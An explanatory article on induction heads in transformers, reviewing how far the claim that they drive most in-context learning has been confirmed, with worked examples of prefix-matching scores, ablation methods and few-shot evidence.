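# Induction heads and the in-context learning phase change: how far a mechanistic generalization was confirmed

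## How a transformer completes a repeated pattern

An induction head is a small component of a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, that continues patterns from earlier in the input. If "Dursley" came after "Mrs" earlier in a text, an induction head raises the probability of "Dursley" when "Mrs" appears again. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic described and named these heads in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), while analyzing very small models by hand. This kind of work is called mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside a trained network.

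A few months later, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) reported in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads form during a short window early in training, which they called the phase change. They proposed that these heads carry out most in-context learning, in which a model uses its input to improve its predictions without changing its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). If they are right, a mechanism that researchers can trace weight by weight explains a change large enough to show in the whole model's training curve. Testing the proposal requires careful definitions, because researchers use both "induction head" and "in-context learning" in more than one sense.

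### Tokens, loss and attention heads

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each position it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. In training, the loss at each position is $-\ln p$, measured in nats, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and a probability of one in a hundred gives a loss of 4.6. When the loss falls by 0.4 nats, the probability of the correct token is about 1.5 times what it was before.

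A transformer passes its input through a stack of layers. Each position in the text has a vector, called the residual stream, which initially represents the token at that position. Each layer reads from the residual stream and adds its results to it. Elhage and colleagues treat the stream as a communication channel, in which information written by an early layer stays available to later layers unless one of them deletes it. Most layers have two parts: attention heads, which move information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately.

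An attention head computes a query vector $q_i$ for the current position $i$ and a key vector $k_j$ for every position $j$ up to and including it. The better a key matches the query, the more attention $A_{ij}$ goes to that position. Leaving out a scaling constant, and writing $x_j$ for the residual stream at position $j$:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_j}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{q_i \cdot k_m}}, \qquad \text{output}_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j$$

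The weights that produce queries and keys determine where the head attends. A separate set, $W_V$ and $W_O$, determines what the head writes. Elhage and colleagues call these the query-key circuit and the output-value circuit, and one can study either while holding the other fixed. An induction head depends on this separation because it attends to a position whose preceding token matches the current one, but copies the token at the position itself.

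### The circuit on a short sequence

Suppose each word and the full stop in the text "Mrs Dursley smiled. Mrs" is one token. The second "Mrs" is at position 5, and the model has to predict the token at position 6.

| Position | Token | Mark from the previous-token head |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mrs | none |
| 2 | Dursley | "after Mrs" |
| 3 | smiled | "after Dursley" |
| 4 | . | "after smiled" |
| 5 | Mrs | "after ." |

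A previous-token head in an early layer makes the marks. Its query-key circuit responds only to position, so every position attends to the one just before it. Its output-value circuit copies the identity of that earlier token into a part of the residual stream that overlaps little with the part that encodes the position's own token. Position 2 then encodes both its own token, "Dursley", and the token before it, "Mrs".

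The induction head sits in a later layer. At position 5, it builds its query from the current token, "Mrs", and its keys from the marks left by the previous-token head. The query matches the key at position 2, where the mark records "Mrs", so most of the attention goes there. The output-value circuit then reads the token at position 2 and writes a vector that raises the logit of "Dursley". When there is no earlier match, the heads that Elhage and colleagues examined attend to a special start token and contribute almost nothing. The previous-token head and the induction head together make up the induction circuit.

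In this circuit, the word "Dursley" does not help draw attention to position 2, but it is all that the head copies from there. The meanings of the two words do not matter either, because the same weights complete any pair A B when A appears again. This generality can also make predictions worse. Olsson and colleagues tracked the loss on individual tokens in the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, where "Mrs Dursley" occurs twice before "Mrs Potter" appears. During the phase change, the loss on that first "Potter" rose because the model had begun to predict another "Dursley".

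Real induction heads do more than this outline describes. Elhage and colleagues studied a two-layer model without MLPs, and a later correction to their paper shows that two of the model's induction heads also use the output of a head that attends to the last several tokens. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) tested the minimal circuit in another two-layer model in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*. They fed the real text to the induction heads only through the minimal circuit's connections, and used unrelated text for every other connection into those heads. This recovered 28.2% of the heads' effect on the loss, measured token by token. The figure rose to 48.6% when they also allowed for first-layer heads that attend from a token to itself and so pass on a second, altered copy of it.

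In a comment published with the 2022 paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported higher figures from a less restrictive test. He replaced the heads' attention patterns with idealized ones and left the rest of the model unchanged. Exact previous-token attention recovered 99% of the loss difference for the previous-token head. For the induction head, attending only to exact matches recovered about 65%, and letting it match on the last two tokens added another 10%. Scherlis fixed only where the heads attend, while Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues restricted all the information reaching them and counted every token's deviation in either direction, so one would expect their figure to be lower. The minimal circuit therefore describes the main behavior of these heads on ordinary text but leaves a good deal unexplained.

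Building the circuit provides better evidence that the outline is correct. In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) wrote one by hand into an otherwise random 12-layer model with 127 million parameters. They used a few statistics measured on a model already trained on English, but none of its weights. After training on 30 million words, the model with the hand-built circuit reached a perplexity (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better) of 70.5, against 88.4 for a model with an ordinary random start, a difference in loss of about 0.23 nats per token. A model that inherited all the inner layers of the English-trained one reached 70.9. The hand-built circuit thus supplied the entire head start that the inherited layers gave, in a model with MLPs and many layers. This advantage shrinks as the ordinary model forms its own circuit.

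### Why one layer falls short, and a second route in GPT-2

In the first layer of a standard transformer, the residual stream at position 2 holds "Dursley" and perhaps the position number, but not the fact that "Mrs" came before. An attention score depends only on the contents of the two positions it compares, so no choice of query and key weights can make a head attend to position 2 because of the token before it. An earlier layer has to add that information to position 2.

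One-layer models without MLPs learn a cruder kind of copying. Elhage and colleagues found that 10 of the 12 heads in one such model mostly copied. Each attended to earlier tokens that could plausibly come next, based on the statistics of the training data, and raised their probability. After "Mrs", such a head might promote an earlier "Dursley" because "Dursley" plausibly follows "Mrs", regardless of what followed "Mrs" earlier in the text. The heads in effect store three-part associations such as "keep … in mind", but imprecisely, so a head that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" also promotes "keep … in bay". Theorists have since proved that a one-layer model would have to be far larger to do the induction task properly. Olsson and colleagues got around this limitation by mixing each key with the key before it.

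OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) can form an induction head in another way. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) notes that GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the residual stream, so a head can copy a position just as it copies a token. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Ji-An, Benna and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps. In the sentence above, a duplicate-token head at position 5 attends to the earlier "Mrs" and copies its position, 1. The induction head uses that position in its query, shifted forward by one, so it attends to position 2 and copies "Dursley". Olsson and colleagues call this pointer arithmetic.

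The standard circuit is called K-composition because the earlier head feeds the later head's key, and the position-based circuit is called Q-composition because the earlier head feeds the query instead. GPT-2 contains both. *Talking Heads* (2024) examines a key-side link from head 11 of layer 4 to head 5 of layer 5. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) had already found that head 11 of layer 4 has one of the two highest scores for previous-token attention in GPT-2 small. The position-based circuit, also called pointer arithmetic, needs position vectors in the residual stream. Anthropic's models did not have them, and neither do models with rotary position encoding, such as the Llama family, which add position information only when a head compares queries with keys.

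### A definition by behaviour

The two circuits behave alike, since both attend to the token after the earlier match and copy it. Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by this behaviour because tracing weights becomes much harder once a model has MLPs. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, an induction head must attend to the token that came right after an earlier occurrence of the current one (prefix matching), and its output must raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying). Real heads meet both conditions to varying degrees.

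The prefix-matching score measures the attention half of the definition. Show the model $n$ different random tokens, then the same $n$ tokens again. A token at position $i$ in the second copy first stood at position $i-n$, and its successor stood at $i-n+1$. The score is the average attention to that successor:

$$\text{prefix-matching score} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=n+1}^{2n} A_{i,\; i-n+1}$$

Suppose that $n$ is 3 and the input is "lamp seven river lamp seven river". An invented head has the following attention pattern in the second copy, with the correct positions in bold:

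| Attention from | 1 lamp | 2 seven | 3 river | 4 lamp | 5 seven | 6 river |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 lamp | 0.10 | **0.80** | 0.05 | 0.05 | – | – |
| 5 seven | 0.20 | 0.05 | **0.60** | 0.10 | 0.05 | – |
| 6 river | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 | **0.70** | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Its score is $(0.80 + 0.60 + 0.70)/3 = 0.70$. A head that spread its attention evenly would score 0.21 on an input this short, and a pure previous-token head would score zero. In a plot of a real attention pattern, the bold cells form a diagonal stripe. Ji-An and colleagues show such a plot for head 1 of layer 5 in GPT-2 small. That head attends mostly to the start of the sequence during the first copy, and the stripe appears when the second copy begins.

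The score expected by chance falls as the sequence gets longer. Fittschen and colleagues show 128 random tokens twice, put chance at 1/128, or about 0.008, and count any head that scores above 0.3 as an induction head. Both the cut-off and the test procedure are conventions. Olsson and colleagues repeat 25 tokens four times and average over ten sequences. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022) also shows the sequence four times, and adds up the attention to every correct earlier position.

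*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) calls the same quantity the "next-token matching score". More confusingly, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) describes the prefix-matching score as attention to the earlier occurrence of the current token. Under that wording, a perfect induction head would score zero and a duplicate-token head would score one. Comparing scores across papers therefore requires checking how each paper computed them.

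A separate copying score, from −1 to 1, measures how strongly a head's output favors the attended token over other tokens. Many studies omit it. Fittschen and colleagues, for example, classify heads by attention alone, which could in principle include a head that attends to the right place but copies nothing.

Testing on random tokens rules out lucky guesses. In ordinary prose, a one-layer copying head can predict "Dursley" after "Mrs" from training statistics, which looks like induction. Training statistics give no reason to expect "seven" after "lamp", so a head that gets this right must be using the earlier occurrence. However, almost nothing people write resembles an exactly repeated random string, so a high score shows that a head can do induction but doesn't show how much of what it does on real text is induction.

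### Two measures of in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues measure in-context learning by how much easier prediction gets as the context grows. They take the average loss at the 50th token of a text and the average loss at the 500th, and compare them:

$$\text{token-loss difference} = L_{50} - L_{500}$$

With this sign, a higher number means more use of context. The 2022 paper calls the measure its in-context learning score and gives it with opposite signs in different places. It acknowledges that the choice of positions is somewhat arbitrary but reports that other positions lead to the same conclusions.

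The other measure, few-shot accuracy, comes from work on GPT-3, the larger successor to GPT-2. It is how often a model answers a new case correctly after seeing a few worked examples of the task in its prompt. This is closer to what most people mean by in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues preferred the loss because it does not depend on a choice of tasks, but conceded that it does not isolate any particular ability.

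Forming induction heads can increase a model's token-loss difference without improving its few-shot accuracy. In a hypothetical model that has just formed them, loss on ordinary documents, where names and phrases recur, falls from 3.2 to 3.1 nats at token 50 and from 3.1 to 2.7 at token 500, so the token-loss difference rises from 0.1 to 0.4. If the same model receives the prompt "hot → cold, big → small, tall →", the current token is the arrow, so literal copying promotes "cold" and "small", which followed the earlier arrows. Both are wrong, and the correct answer, "short", appears nowhere in the prompt, so few-shot accuracy on opposites may not change.

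The model can also improve on such prompts while the token-loss difference stays the same. With further training, it might go from answering 20% of them to answering 60%, while its loss on ordinary text falls by 0.2 nats at both token 50 and token 500, leaving the difference at 0.4. A claim that induction heads drive "in-context learning" may therefore be true on one measure and false on the other.

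### Ablation

Researchers test whether a model depends on a component by removing it and seeing what gets worse. This is called ablation, and Olsson and colleagues compare it to knocking out a gene. To ablate an attention head, researchers run the trained model with that head's output replaced by zero, by an average over many inputs, or by the head's output on unrelated text. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues call the last method resampling.

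Zeroing a component's output can lead to a different conclusion than replacing it with its average. In the English-trained model that Fittschen and colleagues studied, a previous-token head in layer 1 scored 0.99 for previous-token attention and an induction head in layer 5 scored 0.70 for prefix matching. Zeroing the output of the first layer's MLP lowered both scores to 0.03. Replacing that output with its average, the same vector at every position, gave scores of 1.00 and 0.80. The two heads' attention patterns therefore required only a constant vector from the MLP, although the zeroing result alone could suggest that they required information about each token.

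The result of an ablation also depends on how far its effects can spread. In a full ablation, removing a head can affect every later part of the model. Olsson and colleagues mainly used a pattern-preserving ablation, in which they ran the model once, saved all the attention patterns, and ran it again without the chosen head but with the saved patterns forced into place. Under this method, removing the previous-token head does not change where the induction head attends, even though the induction head normally needs the previous-token head to find that position. The copying is therefore attributed to the induction head, and the previous-token head's contribution to it is missed.

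In small attention-only models, Olsson and colleagues found that ablating most non-induction heads increased the token-loss difference, which would suggest that in-context learning had improved. They attribute this to tokens that can be predicted from either general knowledge of the language or the context. When ablation damages the general knowledge, context can improve the predictions more, so the gap in loss between early and late tokens widens. A change in the difference after an ablation is therefore hard to interpret without the loss at both positions.

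## The claim that induction heads drive most in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues hypothesized, citing "preliminary and indirect evidence", that induction heads might be the mechanism for the majority of in-context learning in large transformers. Their hypothesis concerns the token-loss difference, not few-shot accuracy directly, although they also looked at a couple of few-shot tasks.

Exact copying of repeated tokens seems too narrow to explain most of what a large model gains from its context, so the thesis also includes a "fuzzy" version of induction. An ordinary induction head completes A B … A with B. Given A\* B\* … A, where A\* only resembles A, a fuzzy one predicts B, the counterpart of B\*. For example, if a text gives the English phrase "the old house" and then begins a German translation, "das alte", the head promotes "Haus", because "alte" resembles "old" and "house" came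 after "old". Olsson's team compares this to nearest-neighbor prediction, which finds the past case most similar to the present one and predicts the same outcome.

Allowing fuzzy matches makes the thesis more plausible but also harder to refute, because many heads attend to earlier text that resembles the current text in some way. Olsson and colleagues limit this problem by counting a head as an induction head only if it passes the strict test on repeated random tokens. They then look at what else that head does.

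### Some of it or most of it

The claim that induction heads contribute *some* in-context learning nearly follows from their definition. Names and phrases recur in ordinary text, and a head that predicts recurrences must lower the loss on them. The claim that these heads contribute the *majority* is much more demanding, because it requires knowing how much everything else in the model contributes. Olsson and colleagues rated their evidence for the two claims separately:

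| Claim | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute some | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads contribute the majority | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

"Causal" evidence comes mainly from ablation, "correlational" evidence from the timing of events in training, and "mechanistic" evidence from reasoning about how the circuit works. The evidence is weakest for large models, which the thesis is about. Of the paper's six arguments, only the one from timing is rated "medium" for the majority claim in large models. An experiment that altered the architecture is rated "weak", examples of heads with abstract behavior are rated "plausibility", and extrapolation from small models is rated "analogy". The arguments from ablation and from the circuit's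 known workings get no rating for that claim.

### The 34 models

The evidence comes from 34 transformers. Twelve are small models with one to six layers, six with MLPs and six without. The researchers trained each on about 10 billion tokens and saved 200 evenly spaced snapshots of it. They trained another set of small models on books alone. Six full-scale models, which Anthropic also used for other projects, range from 4 layers and 13 million parameters to 40 layers and 13 billion. The remaining models belong to the experiment that altered the architecture.

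The full-scale models provide a much coarser record. Their snapshots come at doubling intervals, so each model has only 15, except the largest, which has 14. One snapshot falls at 2.15 billion tokens. In the four smaller full-scale models, the next falls at about 4.3 billion, so most of the phase change happens between two neighboring points on the graph. Two events within that gap will look simultaneous even if they aren't.

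Each model was trained only once, and all models trained on the same dataset saw the same text in the same order, so an unusual stretch of text could have affected all of them at the same point in training. The models trained on books went through the phase change in the same way, which makes that explanation less likely. This result doesn't show how much the timing would vary between runs of the same model.

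The researchers carried out more than 50,000 head ablations, all on small models. For each one, they ran a model snapshot on 10,000 texts with one head removed. A single run of a model with $N$ parameters takes compute proportional to $N$, and the number of heads grows roughly as $N^{0.33}$, so ablating every head takes compute proportional to about $N^{1.33}$. For a model a thousand times larger, the full set of ablations takes about ten thousand times more compute.

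### What happens during the phase change

Olsson and colleagues place the phase change between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, perhaps 1 to 2% of the way through training for the large models. For the small models they give a somewhat earlier window of about 1 to 3 billion tokens. The token-loss difference is below 0.15 nats before the phase change and about 0.4 nats afterward, and it stays there for the rest of training. They estimate that more than 75% of the final value forms during the phase change, which implies a starting value below 0.1 nats.

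The loss at other positions in the text changes in the same way. Before the phase change, a model's predictions largely stop improving after about the 50th token, but afterward they keep improving as the context grows. The prefix-matching scores of some heads rise steeply during the phase change. One-layer models, which cannot form the standard induction circuit, never develop much of a token-loss difference.

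The change also produces the loss bump. Training loss normally falls quickly at first and then more slowly, but during the phase change it falls faster again for a while, the only time in training that the curve departs from its smooth flattening. The curve averages over so many tokens that learning arithmetic, for example, would hardly show, so a visible bump means that predictions changed across a large share of ordinary text. In small models, the bump is also where the loss curve first separates from that of a one-layer model. Earlier work on scaling laws, the regular relations between a model's size and its loss, had found that one-layer transformers do not fit the pattern of deeper ones. Olsson and colleagues suggest that the lack of induction heads may be the reason.

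The researchers recorded each snapshot's loss on the same 10,000 tokens, each from a different text, to see whether a model had improved evenly or begun to predict different things, which an average loss cannot show. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which these lists of losses vary most, to plot each snapshot as a point in two dimensions. A model's successive snapshots trace a path that turns sharply during the phase change in every model with more than one layer.

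"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" uses a Harry Potter paragraph only as an illustration of how a model's predictions change during the phase change. The loss rises on the first "Potter" but drops steeply on "leys", the last of the four tokens in "The Dursleys", which occurs several times. Most of the large changes are on repeated tokens, as expected if induction heads were responsible.

They also checked whether a scheduled change in the training settings could have caused all this, and concluded that none coincided with the window. This is less clear for the small models. Their learning rate, which sets how large each adjustment to the weights is, rises over the first 1.5 billion tokens, so it stops rising inside the window of 1 to 3 billion. But one-layer models had the same schedule and showed no bump, so the schedule alone cannot produce it, though it might affect when the bump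 comes.

### Removing heads from small models

Timing alone cannot show that induction heads cause the improvement, and Olsson and colleagues regard ablation as by far their strongest evidence. Ablation is easiest to interpret in attention-only models, where the logits are the sum of contributions from the heads and the current token, apart from a final rescaling. The current token's contribution uses no context, so everything the model gains from earlier text has to come through the heads. With the attention patterns held fixed, ablating a head removes its terms from the sum.

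Induction heads accounted for almost all of the token-loss difference in these models from the start of the phase change until the end of training.

A second analysis tested whether ablating a head reverses the phase change token by token. Let $\ell$ be the list of 10,000 losses for a snapshot, and $\ell_{-h}$ the same list with head $h$ ablated. The researchers compared the effect of the ablation with the change between the start and the end of the window:

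$$\text{attribution}_h = (\ell_{-h} - \ell) \cdot \frac{\ell_{\text{end}} - \ell_{\text{start}}}{\lVert \ell_{\text{end}} - \ell_{\text{start}} \rVert}$$

In an invented case with only two tokens, the loss on "leys" falls by 3 nats during the phase change and the loss on "Potter" rises by 1. Ablating a head then raises the loss on "leys" by 1.5 and lowers the loss on "Potter" by 0.5. The attribution is $(1.5 \times -3 + -0.5 \times 1)/\sqrt{10}$, or about −1.6. A negative value means the ablation moves the model's predictions back toward what they were before the phase change. Induction heads had negative values, so they account for the particular tokens that changed as well as the overall score.

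Two results did not fit the pattern, and the researchers could not explain either. The six-layer attention-only model has a head that develops in the second half of training and is not an induction head, yet ablating it also looks like reversing the phase change. In the six-layer model with MLPs, ablating one of the induction heads moves the token-loss difference in the opposite direction from ablating the others.

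Ablation is harder to interpret in models with MLPs, because a head can affect the output through later computations that do not simply add up. Ablating a head might disrupt an MLP that depends on a steady input from it, making the head look important even if it did nothing useful with the context. Ablation might also understate a head's importance. If an MLP combines information from two heads but works well enough with either one, ablating them one at a time makes both look unimportant. Olsson and colleagues therefore concluded that induction heads are the primary mechanism in small attention-only models, but called the same evidence "only suggestive" for models with MLPs.

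*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that ablating a head in a finished model shows that the model needs the head at that stage, but not that the ability arose because the head formed. The 2022 study came closer to showing this by ablating heads at snapshots throughout training, since the dependence appeared just as the heads did. Establishing that the heads' formation caused the ability requires changing when they can form, which was the purpose of the experiment with an altered architecture.

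### Heads that match by meaning

Ablations on small models cannot show whether fuzzy induction exists in large ones. For that, Olsson and colleagues examined individual heads in their 13-billion-parameter model and described three that pass the strict test on random tokens:

| Head | Layer (of 40) | Prefix-matching score | Copying score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 21 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Translation | 7 | 0.85 | 0.20 |
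| Pattern matching | 8 or 26 | 0.94 | 0.69 |

(The paper gives two different layers for the pattern-matching head.)

The researchers tested the translation head on a sentence about a temple in English, French and German. As the model reads the later versions, the head attends to the word in an earlier version whose translation should come next. The usual diagonal stripe in the attention pattern is not straight here, because word order and the number of tokens per word differ between the languages.

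The test for the pattern-matching head used lines such as "April frog: 0" and "blue cherry: 3". The number depends on the combination of categories: 0 for a month and an animal, 1 for a month and a fruit, 2 for a color and an animal, and 3 for a color and a fruit. To predict the number on a new line, the head has to find an earlier line with the same combination, even if the two lines have no words in common. It put about 65% of its attention on correct positions, compared with about a quarter if its attention were spread evenly over the earlier labels. It often skipped lines that shared a word with the current one but had a different combination of categories.

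These two heads support different parts of the fuzzy thesis. The pattern-matching task is what researchers call extractive, because the correct number can be copied from the input. The head needs a fuzzy match to find the right line, but its copying score of 0.69, on a scale from −1 to 1, suggests that it can then copy the number literally. Translation is closer to an abstractive task, since the model has to produce a word that may not have appeared yet. The evidence here is weaker, because the translation head's copying score is only 0.20, and even when it attends to the right word it does not always directly raise the logit of the translation. The researchers guess that later layers process its output further. If so, the head finds the right place in the text, and other components help produce the word.

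"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" offers two possible reasons why one head would do both literal and abstract matching. Literal copying may be a special case of a more general operation, just as copying English is a trivial case of translating from English. Or the head may always perform the same operation but on different inputs. It would match identical words when it reads the raw tokens, and words with similar meanings when it reads representations built by earlier layers, in which "old" and "alte" lie close together.

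Later work suggests more division of labor than this. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* distinguishes token-level induction heads, which copy single tokens, from concept-level ones, which copy whole words and attend to the last token of a multi-token word. The concept-level heads are responsible for word-by-word translation, and the token-level heads for copying nonsense. When the token-level heads are ablated, models paraphrase passages they would otherwise repeat verbatim. These results are evidence for something like fuzzy induction, but they count against the idea that the same heads generally do both fuzzy induction and literal copying. They also make a translation head with a low copying score less surprising.

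It is also unclear how common such heads are. The largest model has 1,600 heads, and the researchers picked these examples by hand, although they report finding many induction heads that translate. They call the examples anecdotal, and their rating of "plausibility" seems right. A head that can match abstract patterns might still account for very little of the token-loss difference.

### From small models to large ones

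Without ablations on the full-scale models, the case that induction heads drive most of their in-context learning depends heavily on extrapolation. It rests partly on the mechanism itself. A nearest-neighbor method improves with more past cases to draw on, and a longer context supplies more cases, so induction heads should help more with later tokens. It also rests on a process of elimination in two-layer attention-only models, where the only other candidates Olsson and colleagues found were simpler copying heads. One-layer models have those heads too, but don't show a comparable improvement in in-context learning. The same reasoning doesn't work for models with many layers and MLPs, because no one has a full list of their mechanisms.

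The rest of the argument is that large and small models look alike. Every model with more than one layer goes through the phase change, reaches about the same token-loss difference, follows a similar path on the map of predictions and forms induction heads. The researchers ask at what size a different mechanism would take over, and why there is no sign of it if one does.

The position of induction heads changes with model size. In small attention-only models, they form in the last layer. In the five- and six-layer models with MLPs, more of them form in the second-to-last layer, and in the 24- and 40-layer models most form in the first half of the network. A large model therefore has many later layers that can process the output of its induction heads. That fits the guess about the translation head, but it also means the heads may play a different role in a large model than in one where they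 write almost directly to the output.

The researchers' main alternative explanation is that other heads form at the same time as induction heads and also improve the model's use of context. The model may learn composition in general during the phase change, so that later heads of many kinds begin to use the output of earlier ones. A small model has few heads available for composition, and induction may take up most of them. In a model with 1,600 heads, the others could together contribute more to in-context learning than the induction heads do.

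This alternative predicts nearly all of the timing evidence. Induction heads would still form in the same window as the loss bump, and one-layer models would still show neither, because they cannot compose heads across layers. Two later findings provide some evidence for the concern, at least for few-shot accuracy. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* attributes that accuracy mainly to function vector heads, whose output encodes the task shown in the examples. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes models that learn abstractive tasks without the usual phase change.

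Olsson and colleagues also considered two earlier results that seemed to conflict with the thesis. O'Connor and Andreas (2021) found that removing every word except the nouns could lower a model's loss, which is odd if the model depends on word order. But this happened only when they retrained the model on the altered text, and the differences were small. Xie and colleagues (2021) found that LSTMs, an older type of network, did better than transformers on an artificial in-context learning task. Olsson and colleagues replied that artificial data may lack the structure that gives transformers their advantage on natural text.

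In a comment published with the paper, Tom Lieberum of the University of Amsterdam reported heads in GPT-2 and in GPT-Neo, an open model of similar design, that appeared to meet the definition of induction heads, mostly from the middle layers onward. This confirmed the more modest part of the claim, that such heads exist in models Anthropic did not train, but Lieberum did not measure how much those models depend on them.

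### The same score at every size

After the phase change, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens is about 0.4 nats in both a two-layer model and a model with 13 billion parameters, and it stays near that value as training continues. This is strange, because larger models and longer training improve almost everything else. The choice of tokens does not explain the result, since the differences between models remained small when Olsson and colleagues compared the last token of an 8,192-token context with various earlier positions. By some of these measures, the small models did slightly more in-context learning than the large ones.

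The large models are still better at every position in the text. They gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, and after that their loss falls by roughly the same amount as a small model's. An invented example shows how this hides the improvement:

| Model | Loss at token 50 | Loss at token 500 | Token-loss difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.4 | 3.0 | 0.4 |
| Large | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.4 |

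The large model is a full nat better at both positions, so subtracting one loss from the other cancels out the improvement. The researchers suggest that its 0.4 nats are also harder to achieve, because a model that already predicts the easy tokens well has less left to gain and may need additional mechanisms to lower its loss by the same amount. They therefore warn that a constant score does not imply that the mechanism stays the same. They think the case that induction heads account for most in-context learning is stronger for models at the phase change than for fully trained models, which are the ones people use.

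This weakens the extrapolation from small models. The equal scores are part of the evidence that large and small models work alike, but a measure that gives a two-layer model the same score as one with 13 billion parameters may not capture how they differ. Barez and colleagues present the measure as a way to separate a model's general competence on short contexts from what it gains with additional context. But the measure counts everything a model learns from the first 50 tokens as general competence, and large models gain the most in the early part of the text.

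Olsson and colleagues could not explain why the models' growing ability and the task's growing difficulty should balance so exactly. They thought it possible that no balancing occurs, because the information a model gets from later context, such as a name that an author has made up and keeps using, might overlap very little with what it can learn in other ways. General knowledge would then not make this information any harder or easier to gain, and a small model with working induction heads could already collect most of it.

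## The claim that other heads drive few-shot learning

Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt found in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) that few-shot accuracy depends mainly on function vector heads, which encode the task that the examples show. By 2024, two studies had seemed to show that induction heads drive few-shot accuracy. Olsson and colleagues had made their case for induction heads with a different measure, the token-loss difference.

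### Early evidence from few-shot tasks

Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, studied OPT-66B, an open Meta model with 66 billion parameters and 4,608 attention heads. Testing the heads one at a time would have taken too much compute, so they used gradients to estimate how sensitive the model's answers on 14 tasks were to each head. They then removed heads, starting with the least important. Average accuracy hardly changed until about 70% of the heads were gone. Heads with high prefix-matching scores tended to be among the important ones, especially for prompts that contained examples.

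This shows only that two rankings overlap, not that the model needs its induction heads. Bansal and colleagues never removed the induction heads alone, and their results give some reason to doubt that the model needs them. Its total prefix-matching score began to fall steeply once 40% of the heads were gone, well before accuracy did, so the model apparently lost a fair amount of its capacity for induction without answering much worse.

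A more direct test came from Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*. They ranked the heads of two open models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, by prefix-matching score and replaced the output of the top 1% or 3% with its average. As a control, they did the same to random heads from the same layers. In one task the model had to label a letter sequence "Foo" if it repeated a pair of letters, as in X H X H, and "Bar" if it was random. In another it had to tell fruit–animal pairs such as "grape shark" from furniture–profession pairs such as "couch soldier". Guessing gives 50% on both. With ten examples in the prompt, Llama-3-8B had the following accuracy:

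| Heads ablated | Repeated letters | Word pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3% | 99.4% |
| Top 1% by prefix matching | 59.7% | 96.2% |
| Random 1% | 85.9% | 99.3% |
| Top 3% by prefix matching | 51.5% | 69.4% |
| Random 3% | 79.7% | 98.3% |

They found a similar pattern on ordinary classification tasks. When the task was to judge whether a sentence is subjective, for example, ablating the top 1% of heads removed 63.8% of what the model gained from ten examples, while ablating random heads removed 11.8%.

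Crosbie and Shutova also left the heads in place and blocked only the attention that fuzzy induction would need. In the word-pair task, a token could no longer attend to tokens that had followed earlier words of its own category, so a fruit could not attend to the animal that came after an earlier fruit. Doing this to the top 1% of heads reduced accuracy about as much as ablating them entirely. This is good evidence that these heads help by matching patterns, and that the matching extends beyond identical tokens.

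However, all of these tasks are extractive, since the labels appear in the examples. The results do not show what happens when the answer is not in the input.

### How researchers found function vectors

To complete "hot → cold, big → small, tall →", a model has to infer from the examples that the task is to give opposites, and then give the opposite of "tall". In October 2023 two groups reported that models represent the task as a vector.

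Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, gave models several examples followed by a dummy query, and saved the residual stream at the arrow after the query, partway through the layers. They then ran the model on a new query without examples and inserted the saved vector at the same point. Averaged over 18 tasks, this preserved about 80 to 90% of the models' few-shot accuracy. Without the vector, accuracy was 10 to 20%. When the examples showed one task and the inserted vector came from another, the model did the vector's task 77 to 95% of the time across three such pairings.

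Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced such vectors to particular attention heads. Their method gives each head a function vector score, in three steps:

1. Run the model on many correct prompts for a task $t$, and average the head's output at the last token. Call this average $\bar{a}_h^{\,t}$.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples so that they no longer show the task, and record the probability the model gives to the correct answer $y$.
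3. Run the shuffled prompt $\tilde{p}$ again with the head's output replaced by the average from step 1, and see how much the probability rises.

$$\text{function vector score}_h = P(y \mid \tilde{p},\ a_h := \bar{a}_h^{\,t}) - P(y \mid \tilde{p})$$

Suppose the prompt is "hot → small, big → cold, tall →" and the model gives "short" a probability of 0.05. If inserting one head's average output from correct prompts about opposites raises this to 0.09, the head scores 0.04 on that prompt. Its final score is the average over many prompts and tasks. The highest final score in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, is roughly 0.053.

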